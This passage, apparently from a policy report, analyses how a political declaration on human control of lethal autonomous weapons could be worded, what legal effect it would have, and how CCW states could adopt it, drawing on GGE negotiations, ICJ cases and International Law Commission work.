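| Stages of a weapon's life | References to design and development as well as use | No references to design and development |
| Manufacture and acquisition | A paragraph on manufacturing and related issues, which the chair deleted on 3 September | No such paragraph |

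The two accounts of the applicable law may differ less than they seem. "International law applicable in armed conflict" consists mostly of IHL, and a campaigner might reasonably describe it as IHL. But a lawyer could argue that some human rights law also applies during war and so falls within the chair's phrase. A drafter could avoid that argument by naming the bodies of law.

The December 2025 draft did not contain the four technical qualities, but the July draft did. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair revised the paragraph to remove the word "adequate" as ambiguous and to extend predictability to a weapon's effects as well as its operation. In another transcript, one delegation welcomed the terms as foundations for meaningful human control. Others objected that IHL did not use them and that states had no shared interpretation of them. The chair kept the terms in the 3 September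 draft and added clarifications, but they were dropped in the final negotiations.

The text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon. This overlaps with predictability, since nobody can understand the likely effects of a weapon that behaves at random. The loss of traceability, which means that investigators can reconstruct what a system detected and why it fired, is more serious. Even if a commander understands a munition's usual effects, an inquiry might be unable to establish why it hit a bus.

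The deletion of the paragraph on manufacturing weakened the prohibitions. The December version would have barred states from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, apart from small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. Without that paragraph, the elements mainly cover use. A state could promise never to use such a weapon and still build or sell it without contradicting the elements, although other rules might prevent this. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the transfer and diversion of these weapons. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. Reuters reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement in particular.

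### The clause on human decisions

A declaration could start from the GGE's elements, which Russia and the United States have both accepted. Governments that want it to add something would have to go beyond those elements.

- Strong: "A person will decide on each attack with current knowledge of the target and its surroundings, and will limit the weapon so that this decision remains sound until the attack ends."
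- Weak: "Humans will retain appropriate levels of judgement over the use of lethal force."

For the 12 munitions on a six-hour search with no radio link, a government can say under the weak wording that the commander exercised appropriate judgement at launch. It could not say so under the strong wording unless it knew that nobody else would enter the valley during those six hours. The 15-minute mission could satisfy both wordings.

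The weak wording would also allow for where American doctrine is heading. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance from April 2026 that envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under the weak wording, the military could decide that monitoring is an appropriate level of judgement. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the military could also decide which decisions are "critical".

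The strong specimen does not require a person to approve every shot. A drafter could add that requirement, or require that people be able to intervene until the last moment. The GGE considered wording under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore objected that this implied constant control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air-defence engagement lasting seconds. The objection is persuasive for incoming missiles but less so for a munition that circles for an hour. A drafter could therefore require the capacity to intervene but exempt defence against projectiles.

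Drafters must also decide what people have to do with their judgement. New Zealand was concerned that the chair's suggested text required only a determination that the attack would be lawful. Under such a text, an officer could determine at noon that an attack complies with the law, learn at one o'clock that refugees have arrived, and leave the weapon running. The second half of the strong specimen, on keeping the decision sound, is meant to prevent this.

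The promise needs limits that a commander can apply, which calls for another clause.

- Strong: "Before each attack, the commander will set the types of target, the area, the duration and the maximum number of strikes, and the weapon will not exceed them."
- Weak: "Measures can include limits on targets, area and duration, taking into account the circumstances."

Bangladesh warned the GGE that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" turn essential safeguards into options. Canada wanted that flexibility and did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC took a position in between, considering all the measures necessary but pointing out that some only require a user to be able to impose a limit, and that none specifies the size of an area or a number of hours. Under the weak specimen, a commander could leave the search area unbounded because the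 circumstances seemed to allow it. The strong specimen would require the commander to choose a boundary, but that boundary could still be very large.

The chair's suggestions for the last week omitted the number of strikes, and Egypt, Ireland, Portugal and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Area and duration do not replace it. A ground system with a large magazine could fire at a hundred vehicles in one valley within ten minutes, and a commander who had expected it to fire at only four might have judged the risk to civilians quite differently.

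Finally, a government that accepts the dignity argument would want a separate clause on people as targets.

- Strong: "We will not develop or use autonomous weapons that a person's presence triggers or that select people as targets."
- Weak: "We will take particular care when autonomous weapons may affect people."

The strong version follows the prohibition the ICRC proposed in August 2026, which covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person. Those words closely resemble the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty, so many governments already know how to interpret them. Under this clause, a state could not field the sentry gun but could keep munitions that search for tanks. The weak version would let it keep the gun in service with a warning sign on the fence. In addition to its ethical argument for the prohibition, the ICRC finds it hard to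 imagine a realistic combat situation in which a machine would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

### Design, testing, training and review

Decisions made years before an attack affect how much a commander can know about it. The GGE's final elements include measures at various stages of a weapon's life but no longer mention design and development, so a declaration would have to restore this earliest stage.

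- Strong: "We will not field an autonomous weapon until realistic tests have established how often it attacks the wrong object, and until its users have shown that they understand the results."
- Weak: "We will take appropriate steps to test autonomous weapons and to train the personnel who use them."

The weak wording would let a military test a munition on an empty desert range and then use it in a city. The strong wording requires tests that resemble the intended use. The July draft came close to this, with evaluation in "realistic and variable operational environments", as the ICRC described it. A requirement to publish error rates would go further than any GGE draft, and armed forces would resist it because an enemy could use the information.

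The wording on training involves a similar choice. The December draft required states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limits "are understood". On 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair told the GGE that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states should instead ensure that these things *can* be understood. He had a point, since no ministry can guarantee what an operator understands. But a clear manual would satisfy the new wording even if operators never read it. A drafter could ask for something a ministry can verify, such as a test that operators must pass before they may activate the weapon.

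The December draft also asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". A stricter clause could require exercises in which the system gives wrong advice and trainers record how many operators notice.

Legal reviews need their own clause because software changes after a weapon enters service.

- Strong: "We will review every new autonomous weapon, and every change that significantly affects how it selects targets, and will publish our method and a summary of each conclusion."
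- Weak: "We will conduct legal reviews in accordance with our respective obligations."

A manufacturer may sell a munition that recognises three types of tank and later send an update that adds lorries. The strong clause requires a second review, while the weak one requires it only if national law does. Under the weak clause, a state outside Additional Protocol I could argue that it has no duty to conduct a review, and Turkey was careful to preserve that freedom.

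The December draft called for a review of any modification that significantly affected target selection, but only encouraged the voluntary exchange of practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. That balance may be realistic. A government can explain how it reviews a weapon without revealing how to defeat it, and publishing just the review method would give other states a basis for comparison.

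### Reporting and follow-up meetings

If states do not report on how they carry out a political declaration, outsiders can only guess whether they comply. Under the 2023 declaration, endorsing states make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, and continue to discuss the subject. They held their first plenary meeting in March 2024. Each government decides what information is appropriate to release, so a press statement on responsible AI may be enough.

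- Strong: "Each state will report by 1 March every year on the autonomous weapons it fields, the limits it sets on their use and any strike on an unintended target. We will meet every year to examine the reports."
- Weak: "We will share appropriate information on a voluntary basis and continue our discussions."

The weak clause asks governments to share only "appropriate" information. If a munition hits a school bus, a government can investigate in private and report nothing, and nobody can prove that it broke its commitment. The strong clause sets a fixed date for disclosure, so if the government didn't disclose the strike by then, everyone, including the other endorsers, could see that it had broken its word.

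The GGE's work offers little to build on for incident reporting, since its December draft left investigations to each state. On 3 September, the chair said he had cut the equivalent paragraph to its essence so that it would not interfere in internal matters. A group that is sensitive about domestic investigations would be unlikely to accept a public list of mistaken strikes. Drafters could begin with less sensitive information, such as national policies and training standards, and ask for incident reports only where a state has already acknowledged the strike.

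### Leaving later law open

The last clause covers how the declaration relates to a possible treaty. Supporters of a protocol fear that states will settle for a declaration instead, while opponents fear that the declaration will develop into a protocol.

- Strong: "We regard this declaration as a step towards a legally binding instrument and will support the opening of negotiations on one."
- Weak: "This declaration is without prejudice to the nature of any future instrument."

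A government could endorse the weak version and still block a negotiating mandate. Blocking the mandate would be inconsistent with endorsing the strong version, though the government could still reject the resulting treaty. The advantage of the weak clause is that almost everyone can accept it. The GGE used similar language when it recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

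The declaration also needs to protect existing law, which a drafter could do by adding the sentence "Nothing in this declaration limits or replaces any obligation under international law." Otherwise, a state whose weapon had killed civilians might argue that it had met the declaration's standard of human judgement and had no further obligations. Under the added sentence, the state would still have to show that the attack was lawful.

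## What a non-binding declaration does in law

A political declaration on human control would create no legal obligations of its own if its wording and the circumstances of its adoption showed that states did not intend any. Its title would not determine whether it was binding. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". States can therefore call a binding treaty a declaration, or a non-binding document a convention.

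### How courts tell a treaty from a declaration

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, has developed the test in cases about boundaries and islands. In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and issued a joint press communiqué, which recorded that they had "decided" that the ICJ should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed. When Greece brought the case alone the next year, Turkey replied that the communiqué was not an agreement under international law.

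The International Court of Justice (1978) knew of no rule preventing a communiqué from being a binding agreement. It looked at the terms of the communiqué between Greece and Turkey and the circumstances in which the two governments had drawn it up, and these counted against Greece's claim that it could sue alone. Turkey had said for months that it would go to court only jointly with Greece, under a special agreement that defined the issues. The prime ministers had also brought forward a meeting of experts on the seabed, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate right to sue. The judges found, by 12 votes to 2, that they had no jurisdiction.

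Bahrain was less successful with a similar argument. In December 1990 its foreign minister signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha with his counterparts from Qatar and Saudi Arabia. He later said that he had meant only to record a political understanding, and that Bahrain's constitution would not have let him sign a territorial treaty that took effect at once. The International Court of Justice held in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994) that the minutes were a binding agreement because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted. It found it unnecessary to consider what either minister had privately intended.

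A government that endorses a declaration therefore cannot rely on saying later that it meant the text to be only political. If a defence minister signs a paper in which "the parties agree that a person shall approve each strike" and agree to send any dispute to the International Court of Justice, the title "Declaration" would probably do little to show that the paper is not binding.

A text that looks like a treaty can also turn out not to be binding. In *Land and Maritime Delimitation* (2025), the International Court of Justice found that the "Bata Convention" was not a treaty in force between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea. Gabon said the two countries' presidents had signed it in 1974, and had registered it with the United Nations. The text had ten articles on borders and islands, but parts of it seemed to make the promises depend on later agreements. There was too little evidence about the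 signing to help. The strongest evidence was the conduct of the two governments. They never carried out the convention, and neither invoked it when they negotiated over the same questions between 1979 and 2003.

In the Bahrain case, later conduct made no difference because the commitments in the text were clear. It seems to matter more when a text is ambiguous. But some international lawyers have urged caution about applying the Bata judgment widely, since the main question there was whether the text was a treaty or only a draft of one. Santalova reports this in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*.

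The GGE's argument over "shall" and "should" concerned this kind of evidence. "Shall" usually indicates a legal duty and "should" a recommendation, but neither word is conclusive on its own. Greece lost even though it pointed out that the original French text of the communiqué used "doivent" ("must") for how the two countries were to resolve their problems.

According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Enclosure (1) to COMDTINST 5710.3*, the US State Department does not normally treat vague or very general undertakings as international agreements. By that standard, a promise to "retain appropriate levels of judgement" would hardly need a disclaimer saying it is non-binding. A government has more reason to include one if it promises that a person will approve each strike, because that promise is precise enough for a treaty. *Twilight existence of nonbinding international agreements* adds that the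 test is hard to apply when governments use general language but want others to take their undertakings seriously, which is why readers disagreed about the Yalta and Potsdam agreements. A declaration on human control could easily cause the same difficulty.

### The International Law Commission's current work

Drafters can remove most of the doubt by stating in the declaration that it is not legally binding. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that works to codify and develop international law, has been studying the effect of such a statement. In 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on "non-legally binding international agreements".

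Under the draft conclusions, whether an agreement is binding depends on the intention of the participating states. An express statement that the agreement is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to identify that intention. Mathias Forteau, the French lawyer who leads the work, had proposed "sufficient" alone. Fife (2026), the chair of the drafting committee, explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that the rest of a text might contradict its disclaimer. A clause that sends disputes to a court could do so, because a court can hardly rule on a breach if nobody has a legal obligation. Some members wanted a disclaimer to create a presumption that the text is not binding, but others opposed this. Members also stressed that leaving out the disclaimer does not by itself make a text binding.

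The committee avoided treaty terms, writing "participants" instead of "parties" and "adoption" instead of "conclusion". Anyone drafting a declaration on human control could do the same without any disadvantage.

The law is less clear when states want one binding clause in an otherwise political text. Santalova gives two examples from agreements against crime at sea, the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment. Each says it is not legally binding except for one provision, on mutual assistance in one and consultations in the other. Forteau had written that a binding provision automatically turns the whole agreement into a treaty, but after the debate he said he would address these exceptional cases in his commentary. The answer would matter to governments that wanted to make only the annual reports under a declaration compulsory, because if that clause made the declaration a treaty,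 many of them would need their parliaments' approval for all of it.

The Commission took up the topic in 2023 and has not finished its work, partly because a UN funding crisis shortened its 2025 session and delayed the debate by a year. It adopted its latest report on 30 July 2026, and the General Assembly's legal committee began discussing it on 26 October, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission*. In 2027 Forteau is due to propose a list of indicators for texts that have no disclaimer, and conclusions on the legal implications of non-binding agreements. The finished conclusions will only offer clarification and will not bind states.

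### How a declaration can still affect the law

The Commission defines a non-binding agreement as one that "as such" creates no rights or obligations. The words "as such" mean that a declaration could still affect a state's legal position through other rules.

In international law, a state can bind itself by making a public promise. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. The French president and his ministers then announced publicly that these tests would end, and in the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of 1974 the International Court of Justice held that the promise bound France. The *Separate Opinion of Judge Lachs* in the Aegean case (Lachs, 1978) quotes the condition that a state must give the undertaking "publicly, and with an intent to be bound", though it need not do so during negotiations.

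The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) base the binding force of a state's unilateral promise on good faith. To be binding, the promise must be clear and specific. Other states may rely on a binding promise and require the state that made it to keep it, and that state may not revoke it arbitrarily. The promise does not oblige other states to do the same.

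Endorsing a declaration that calls itself non-binding would not normally create a legal obligation, because it shows that the state does not intend to be bound. The risk is that a leader creates one by adding a stronger statement. If a president told the UN General Assembly, "We will never field a weapon that selects people as targets, and we accept this as a legal obligation", the speech could bind the country even though the declaration did not.

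A declaration can also affect how courts read an existing treaty. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later agreements between its parties about what it means, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. According to Fife, some members of the Commission recalled that an agreement need not be binding to count as such practice.

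The rule of proportionality in Additional Protocol I, for example, applies to an "attack". If all the protocol's parties declared that strikes several hours apart are separate attacks, a court would have to consider that reading, and a commander would find it harder to justify a week of strikes with a single assessment. A declaration has this effect only if the treaty's parties share the understanding and it concerns the treaty's meaning. The two dozen or so states that endorsed the Paris declaration cannot establish a shared understanding on behalf of the other parties. Even a consensus in the CCW would not be enough by itself, because many parties to Additional Protocol I have not joined the CCW. A smaller group's declaration could still help a court interpret the treaty, but it would carry less weight.

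Finally, a declaration can serve as evidence of customary law. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A declaration can help show that belief, depending on its wording. "Existing law requires commanders to cancel an attack on people who are surrendering" expresses a view about the law, while "we will keep humans involved" is only a promise. A declaration that is labelled non-binding and mostly lists what states "should" do is weak evidence. If the endorsing states then fielded weapons that contradicted it, their conduct would be evidence against the rule.

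Members of the Commission were more cautious about estoppel, which prevents a state from going back on a position if another state has relied on it and been harmed as a result. Fife also points out that an agreement that is not binding under international law can have binding effects under a country's own law. For instance, a defence ministry might copy the declaration's limits on area and duration into its standing orders. Its officers would then have to obey those limits, though no foreign government could legally require them to.

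### Turkey's statement of September 2026

Governments try to guard against these effects before they accept a text. On 4 September 2026, shortly before the GGE adopted its set of elements, Turkey stated for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements do not create new legal obligations or change existing ones. This statement, which appears in a United Nations transcript, makes it very hard to argue that Turkey intended to bind itself.

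Turkey's other reservations dealt with the less direct effects. Its narrow reading of "must" makes it hard to use the elements to extend a treaty to a state that has not joined it. Because Turkey refused to recognise the paragraphs as settled customary law, others cannot cite its consent as evidence of a legal belief. Turkey also said that the references to control and human judgement add nothing to IHL, so if a court must decide whether IHL requires a person to be able to stop a strike, Turkey can argue that the elements did not change the law.

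In the policy part of its statement, Turkey said it did not want the group's work to become a step towards a treaty or the basis for one, and that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. It asked for the statement to appear in the meeting's record and on the CCW's website, and the chair agreed.

Such a statement protects the government that makes it but does not change the text. Other states can still treat the same paragraphs as existing law, and if a customary rule already binds Turkey, declining to recognise the rule does not release Turkey from it. If most governments made similar statements, however, the elements would be almost useless as evidence of custom. A state endorsing a declaration could attach the same kind of statement to it.

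### Legal limits

States can adopt a declaration quickly because it doesn't involve most of the procedures and duties that come with a treaty, but their absence also limits what a declaration can do.

- Ratification: a government can usually endorse a declaration without asking its parliament. The legislature may never debate the promise, and the next government inherits no legal commitment.
- National law: endorsing states have no duty to change their laws. By contrast, the CCW's amended protocol on mines requires its parties to take legislative and other measures against violations.
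- Verification: no state gains a right to inspect another's weapons or software, though a CCW protocol might not provide one either.
- Responsibility: breaking the declaration is not in itself a breach of international law, so other states cannot claim compensation for it.
- Withdrawal: a state can leave by sending a letter or making an announcement. Leaving a CCW protocol takes a year from the date of notice, and a state that is at war when the year ends remains bound until the conflict is over.

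A dispute between Rwanda and the United Kingdom shows what a treaty can add to a non-binding document. The law firm Aceris Law recounts that in 2022 the two governments signed a non-binding memorandum setting out a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. After the UK Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful, they signed a binding treaty in December 2023. Rwanda later claimed that the United Kingdom had broken its promises on money and on resettling refugees. It could take these claims to a tribunal formed under Article 22 of the treaty, and the tribunal issued its award on 15 May 2026, according to Transnational Dispute Management (2026). With only the memorandum, Rwanda could have complained but would have had no treaty obligation to enforce.

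Rwanda had a tribunal because the treaty provided for one. The CCW does not provide for one, so a breach of a protocol on autonomous weapons would be unlawful but might never come before a court.

### An invented case: guns that choose human targets

Suppose a state called Arvania endorses a non-binding declaration that includes a promise not to use autonomous weapons that select people as targets. Two years later it is at war with its neighbour, Belmark, and installs guns along the front line. The guns recognise human shapes and fire without anyone's approval. In the first week they kill four advancing Belmark soldiers, a wounded soldier who has dropped his rifle and is crawling away, and a farmer.

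Because Arvania endorsed the declaration, the other endorsing states can say it broke its word when it switched on the guns. They can demand an explanation at the next follow-up meeting, recall their ambassadors, cancel joint exercises or stop selling Arvania spare parts, unless a treaty obliges them to continue. They could have done all this without the declaration, but it gives them a shared reason to act and makes Arvania's denials less convincing. They cannot claim compensation for the broken promise or suspend their own treaty obligations towards Arvania because of it. Arvania can also withdraw its endorsement at any time.

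Belmark has a stronger claim under existing IHL, but it depends on whom the guns shot and how they work. No treaty rule expressly prohibits a weapon just because it selects people, and the deaths of the four advancing soldiers may well be lawful. The other two deaths are different because IHL protects civilians and soldiers put out of action by wounds. Belmark can argue that the guns cannot recognise such people and that using them is therefore indiscriminate.

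If Belmark is right, Arvania must stop using the guns in this way and make reparation, even if no individual meant to kill the farmer. Belmark may respond with proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending a fisheries agreement, but it may not attack Arvania's civilians in return. Third states can also act, because the parties to the Geneva Conventions have undertaken to "ensure respect" for those treaties. Prosecutors could investigate the commander but would have to prove he was personally at fault.

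Belmark needs evidence of what the sensors detected and how often the guns make mistakes, but Arvania holds that information. Until the guns have shot someone they should not have, Belmark may have little to show a court. The declaration could help slightly. If Arvania endorsed a sentence stating that existing law requires users to be able to recognise surrender, Belmark can quote it when the two governments argue about what IHL means.

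Suppose that Arvania had also joined a CCW protocol containing the same prohibition. Using the guns would break the law from the first day, whoever they shot, and Belmark would not have to prove anything about their error rate. The other parties could demand that Arvania switch off the guns and give assurances that it would not use them again. Arvania could not free itself from the prohibition by withdrawing during the war.

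Even so, Arvania might claim that a soldier in a bunker approves every shot, and no inspector would have the right to go in and check. Belmark could take the case to the International Court of Justice only if Arvania had accepted the court's jurisdiction. A government that wanted such guns might also never have joined the protocol, and Belmark would then have to rely on existing international humanitarian law.

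## How a declaration could be adopted or endorsed under the CCW

Governments could adopt a political declaration by consensus of all the CCW's parties, issue it as the statement of a group of parties, negotiate it outside the convention, or adopt it together with a protocol. The choice affects how strong the text can be, because it determines whose agreement the drafters need.

### Adoption by all the parties

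On this route, the GGE drafts a text and the parties adopt it at an annual meeting or a Review Conference. The work starts with a mandate, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) traces the GGE's last mandate to paragraph 20 of the report of the 2023 meeting. The GGE's chair then circulates drafts, delegations amend them, and the group sends the parties a report with recommendations. At the 2026 Review Conference, the report on LAWS went first to Main Committee II, which also considers proposals for new protocols, and then to the full conference.

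Only parties can block a decision, but other states may help shape the text. Nigeria, which had signed the convention but not yet joined it, and Singapore, an observer, took part in the GGE's 2022 sessions (United Nations, 2022). Both have since become parties.

A reluctant government can object in the GGE and again at the meeting that receives the GGE's report. It can also hold up the meeting itself by disputing the rules of procedure. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a transcript of the preparatory committee's first day in September, shows Russia saying it would treat the rules as unconfirmed if non-governmental groups spoke on subjects outside their specialism or accused states of anything. In November, Russian objections to the rules forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries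 agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). A dispute over who may speak could therefore hold up a finished declaration on human control.

The parties can also make decisions between meetings by a written silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a party objects before a deadline. They endorsed the Swiss nominee for president of the Review Conference this way in June 2026. Adopting a declaration this way would be unusual, and one objection would still block it.

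If the parties agree, they can publish the text as an annex to a meeting's report. They did this with the Guiding Principles, which are in Annex III of the 2019 report (Article 36, 2019). The annex's title describes the principles as "affirmed by the Group of Governmental Experts", so they read as the work of experts even though the parties endorsed them.

A Review Conference can instead put the commitment in its own final declaration, in which the parties speak for themselves. In 2021 the Sixth Review Conference affirmed in its final declaration that IHL continues to apply fully to LAWS. A draft of the 2006 declaration, published by the United Nations, shows how delegations write these texts. Notes mark each paragraph as new or identify the earlier declaration it came from and whether it has been modified. If one final declaration included a sentence on human decisions, drafters would probably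 start from it at the next Review Conference. The next one after 2026 is likely to be in 2031, but the annual meetings come sooner.

A consensus text has no list of signatories and is associated with all 128 parties, including governments that said nothing or sent nobody. A government with doubts can record its own interpretation, as Turkey did in September 2026.

A declaration on human control would need a sentence in which states commit themselves to keeping humans in control of lethal force. Endorsing the GGE's set of elements would not make that commitment, because states would only be approving a list of possible contents for an instrument.

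Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) drafted an outline of this kind for the GGE, with a preamble followed by commitments by the High Contracting Parties. The parties would promise not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would develop and use other weapons with autonomous functions only under conditions such as legal review and appropriate human control throughout the weapon's life. The seven states called these "possible consensus recommendations", but the paper could have served as a political declaration with a new title and an opening "We".

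### "Takes note of", "welcomes" and "endorses"

The parties must choose a verb to describe how they receive any document the GGE sends them. Diplomats argue over the verb because it shows how far a conference accepts the document.

- "Takes note of" records that the document exists. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that in its own texts the phrase is neutral and expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and diplomats elsewhere generally read it the same way.
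- "Welcomes" expresses approval of the document or of the work behind it, without accepting every sentence.
- "Endorses" means that the conference approves the content and gives it political support.

None of these verbs creates a legal obligation by itself, but the choice matters later, when governments argue about what they accepted. Suppose a conference receives a declaration that says a person will decide on each attack, and a party then fields munitions that spend a day searching a province for targets without a radio link. If the conference only took note of the declaration, the party can reply that it never agreed with it. If the conference welcomed the declaration, the party can say that it appreciated the effort but had reservations about that sentence. If the conference endorsed it, the party has to explain how its munitions fit the text or admit that it has changed its position.

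The GGE recommended that the Review Conference "consider and endorse" the set of elements. The United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee's next day shows reactions that cut across the usual division over a treaty. Russia, which opposes new rules, and India both hoped the conference would endorse the GGE's report. Norway, which wants negotiations on an instrument, found clear shortcomings in the elements but asked for an endorsement in the conference's "solemn declaration". Panama, which wants a protocol, had complained that the elements lacked ethical considerations and practical guidance on human control, and suggested that the conference only take note of them.

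Panama's choice makes sense for a government that fears a weak text will become the standard. If the text is a starting point for negotiations, Norway's choice makes sense because opponents would find an endorsed text harder to reopen. Supporters of a strong declaration would face the same choice if consensus produced a weak one.

### A declaration by a group of parties

States that cannot get consensus can issue a declaration in their own names. One or two governments write a draft and look for co-sponsors. The group then reads the text out or submits it as a working paper, which the secretariat numbers and publishes with the meeting's other documents. Nobody outside the group has to approve the text. The conference receives the declaration but does not adopt it, so the declaration commits only the states named in it.

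Governments turned to a political declaration in 2006, at the Third Review Conference, after failing to agree on a protocol on anti-vehicle mines. These mines are meant for tanks, but they also blow up buses and aid convoys. One preamble paragraph in the conference's draft final declaration contained only the label "MOTAPM" (mines other than anti-personnel mines), as a placeholder for whatever the parties could agree on.

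About two dozen states, including the United States, then issued their own declaration that they intended to follow, as national policy, the main rules they had wanted in the protocol. Any anti-vehicle mines they used outside marked areas would be detectable and would stop working after a limited time. Their armed forces could start applying these rules without waiting for the states that had refused the protocol, but those states had made no commitment to follow them.

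Twenty years later there is still no protocol. New Zealand told the preparatory committee in 2026 that the subject was unfinished business, and Norway wanted the Review Conference to set up a framework for regular attention to it. The European Union (2025) regretted that a few countries, including Russia, had blocked even discussion of these mines in previous years. The declaration may have changed how its signatories used mines, but it did not bring the opponents closer to a common rule. A group declaration on human control would carry the same risk, particularly if the states most likely to field the weapons did not join.

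A recent joint statement on LAWS shows how quickly states can organise a group text. In September 2025 Brazil read it out in the GGE on behalf of 39 parties, with the support of three observer states. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) became a working paper for the parties' annual meeting that November. By then 42 parties supported it. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, and Malawi was no longer listed. Samoa was also no longer listed, which left Kiribati and Thailand as the supporting observers.

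In the paper, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) write for the whole group that the chair's rolling text is a "sufficient basis for negotiations" of an instrument. They declare that they are ready to negotiate within the CCW and invite all other parties to support this. The published version is dated 26 November, 12 days after the meeting ended, which shows that a working paper depends little on the conference.

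The paper's 42 parties include France, Germany, Italy, Mexico and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or the United Kingdom. They promise nothing about their own weapons, and on the human role they only note "growing convergence" around context-appropriate human judgement and control. The paper is therefore a declaration about what the CCW should do next. A group that wanted to declare how its armed forces will behave would probably find fewer co-sponsors. Support for negotiations still kept growing, and in September 2026 Brazil delivered a statement for 47 states that it had drafted with Ireland and Norway.

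Opponents cannot stop a group from publishing its text, but they may be able to keep the conference from discussing it. Russia told the preparatory committee that Main Committee II could take up new issues only if they already had consensus. This restriction would matter less for a declaration on LAWS, which are already on the agenda, than it has for mines.

### A text negotiated outside the convention

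Governments can also endorse a declaration outside the CCW's procedures. Typically, one government or a small group writes a draft and invites all interested states to comment. It revises the draft over several rounds and then hosts a conference where governments endorse the result. The organisers decide when the text is finished. They usually keep a public list of endorsing states, and others can endorse the declaration later.

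This route is open to the more than 60 UN members that have not joined the CCW, which could add significantly to the number of endorsements. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call for negotiations, according to the ICRC as quoted by Anews, far more than are party to the CCW. The General Assembly could also adopt a declaration by majority vote, although a state that voted against it would probably feel little commitment to it.

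States can press to weaken a declaration even when none of them has a veto. Reaching Critical Will's *Report on the March 2021 consultations on a political declaration* describes the consultations Ireland led on a declaration about explosive weapons in towns and cities. Israel objected that civilian harm was not a defined term, and wanted the text merely to encourage states to avoid indiscriminate attacks, which IHL already prohibits. An objection like this can block a text under the CCW's rules, but the organisers of a process outside the CCW can weigh the change against the value of one more endorsement and refuse it.

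Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) urged countries to find another forum for a treaty because nearly ten years of CCW meetings had not produced even voluntary commitments. The same reasoning would apply more easily to a declaration, because it needs no ratification. After the 2026 Review Conference, some observers and former military officials again said that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW.

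Several governments oppose taking the issue outside the CCW. Russia told the preparatory committee that discussing LAWS in other forums would be counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned that spreading the discussion over several forums could deepen divisions, and India opposed parallel sets of rules. Their concern is reasonable, because if one text required "control and human judgement" and another "meaningful human control", a government could cite whichever suited its weapons. But governments have already issued declarations outside the CCW, in 2023 and 2025, so keeping a new one inside the CCW would not restore a single standard.

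### A protocol together with a declaration

In a mixed package, states would put some rules in a binding protocol and others in a political declaration. The GGE would draft both, and the parties would adopt both by consensus. The declaration could take effect at once, but the protocol would take effect only after twenty states consented to it.

A protocol could prohibit autonomous weapons that select people as targets, while a declaration covered training, testing and information exchange. A government unwilling to accept the prohibition in law could still support the declaration, provided it did not block the protocol's adoption. Putting the political promises in a separate document would also avoid the uncertainty, discussed by the International Law Commission, over texts that are partly binding.

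The CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war already combines legal duties to clear or help clear unexploded munitions with a technical annex of best practices that states apply voluntarily. Norway referred to the mandates for that protocol in September 2026. It wanted negotiations on LAWS to aim for a legally binding instrument without excluding guidelines and practical measures. Switzerland was also open to combining legally and politically binding elements, and France tried to build support for such a combination in November, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

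The difficulty is deciding whether to adopt the declaration and the protocol together or separately. If the parties must adopt them as one package, an objection to the protocol also holds up the declaration. If they can adopt them separately, a government can accept the declaration and block the protocol. Supporters of a protocol would therefore want a single package, while opponents would want separate adoption.

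### The four-state paper and Article 8

Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore set out the "avenues" available within the CCW in a working paper for the September 2026 preparatory committee. According to the United Nations transcript, Belgium said the paper considers possible decisions on a future mandate, different options for an instrument and other possible measures. The four states did not recommend any of these and left out every option outside the convention.

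The neutrality was probably useful, because the four did not all want the same thing. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument. Singapore warned that a premature treaty without the states with significant capabilities in these weapons would hardly be effective. It mentioned a mandate for more detailed legal, operational and technical work.

New Zealand and Ireland welcomed the paper as a basis for choosing the next step. Brazil rejected one of the avenues the paper listed, which was simply to continue the GGE's existing discussions. Panama pointed to paragraph 13, which refers to Article 8 of the CCW.

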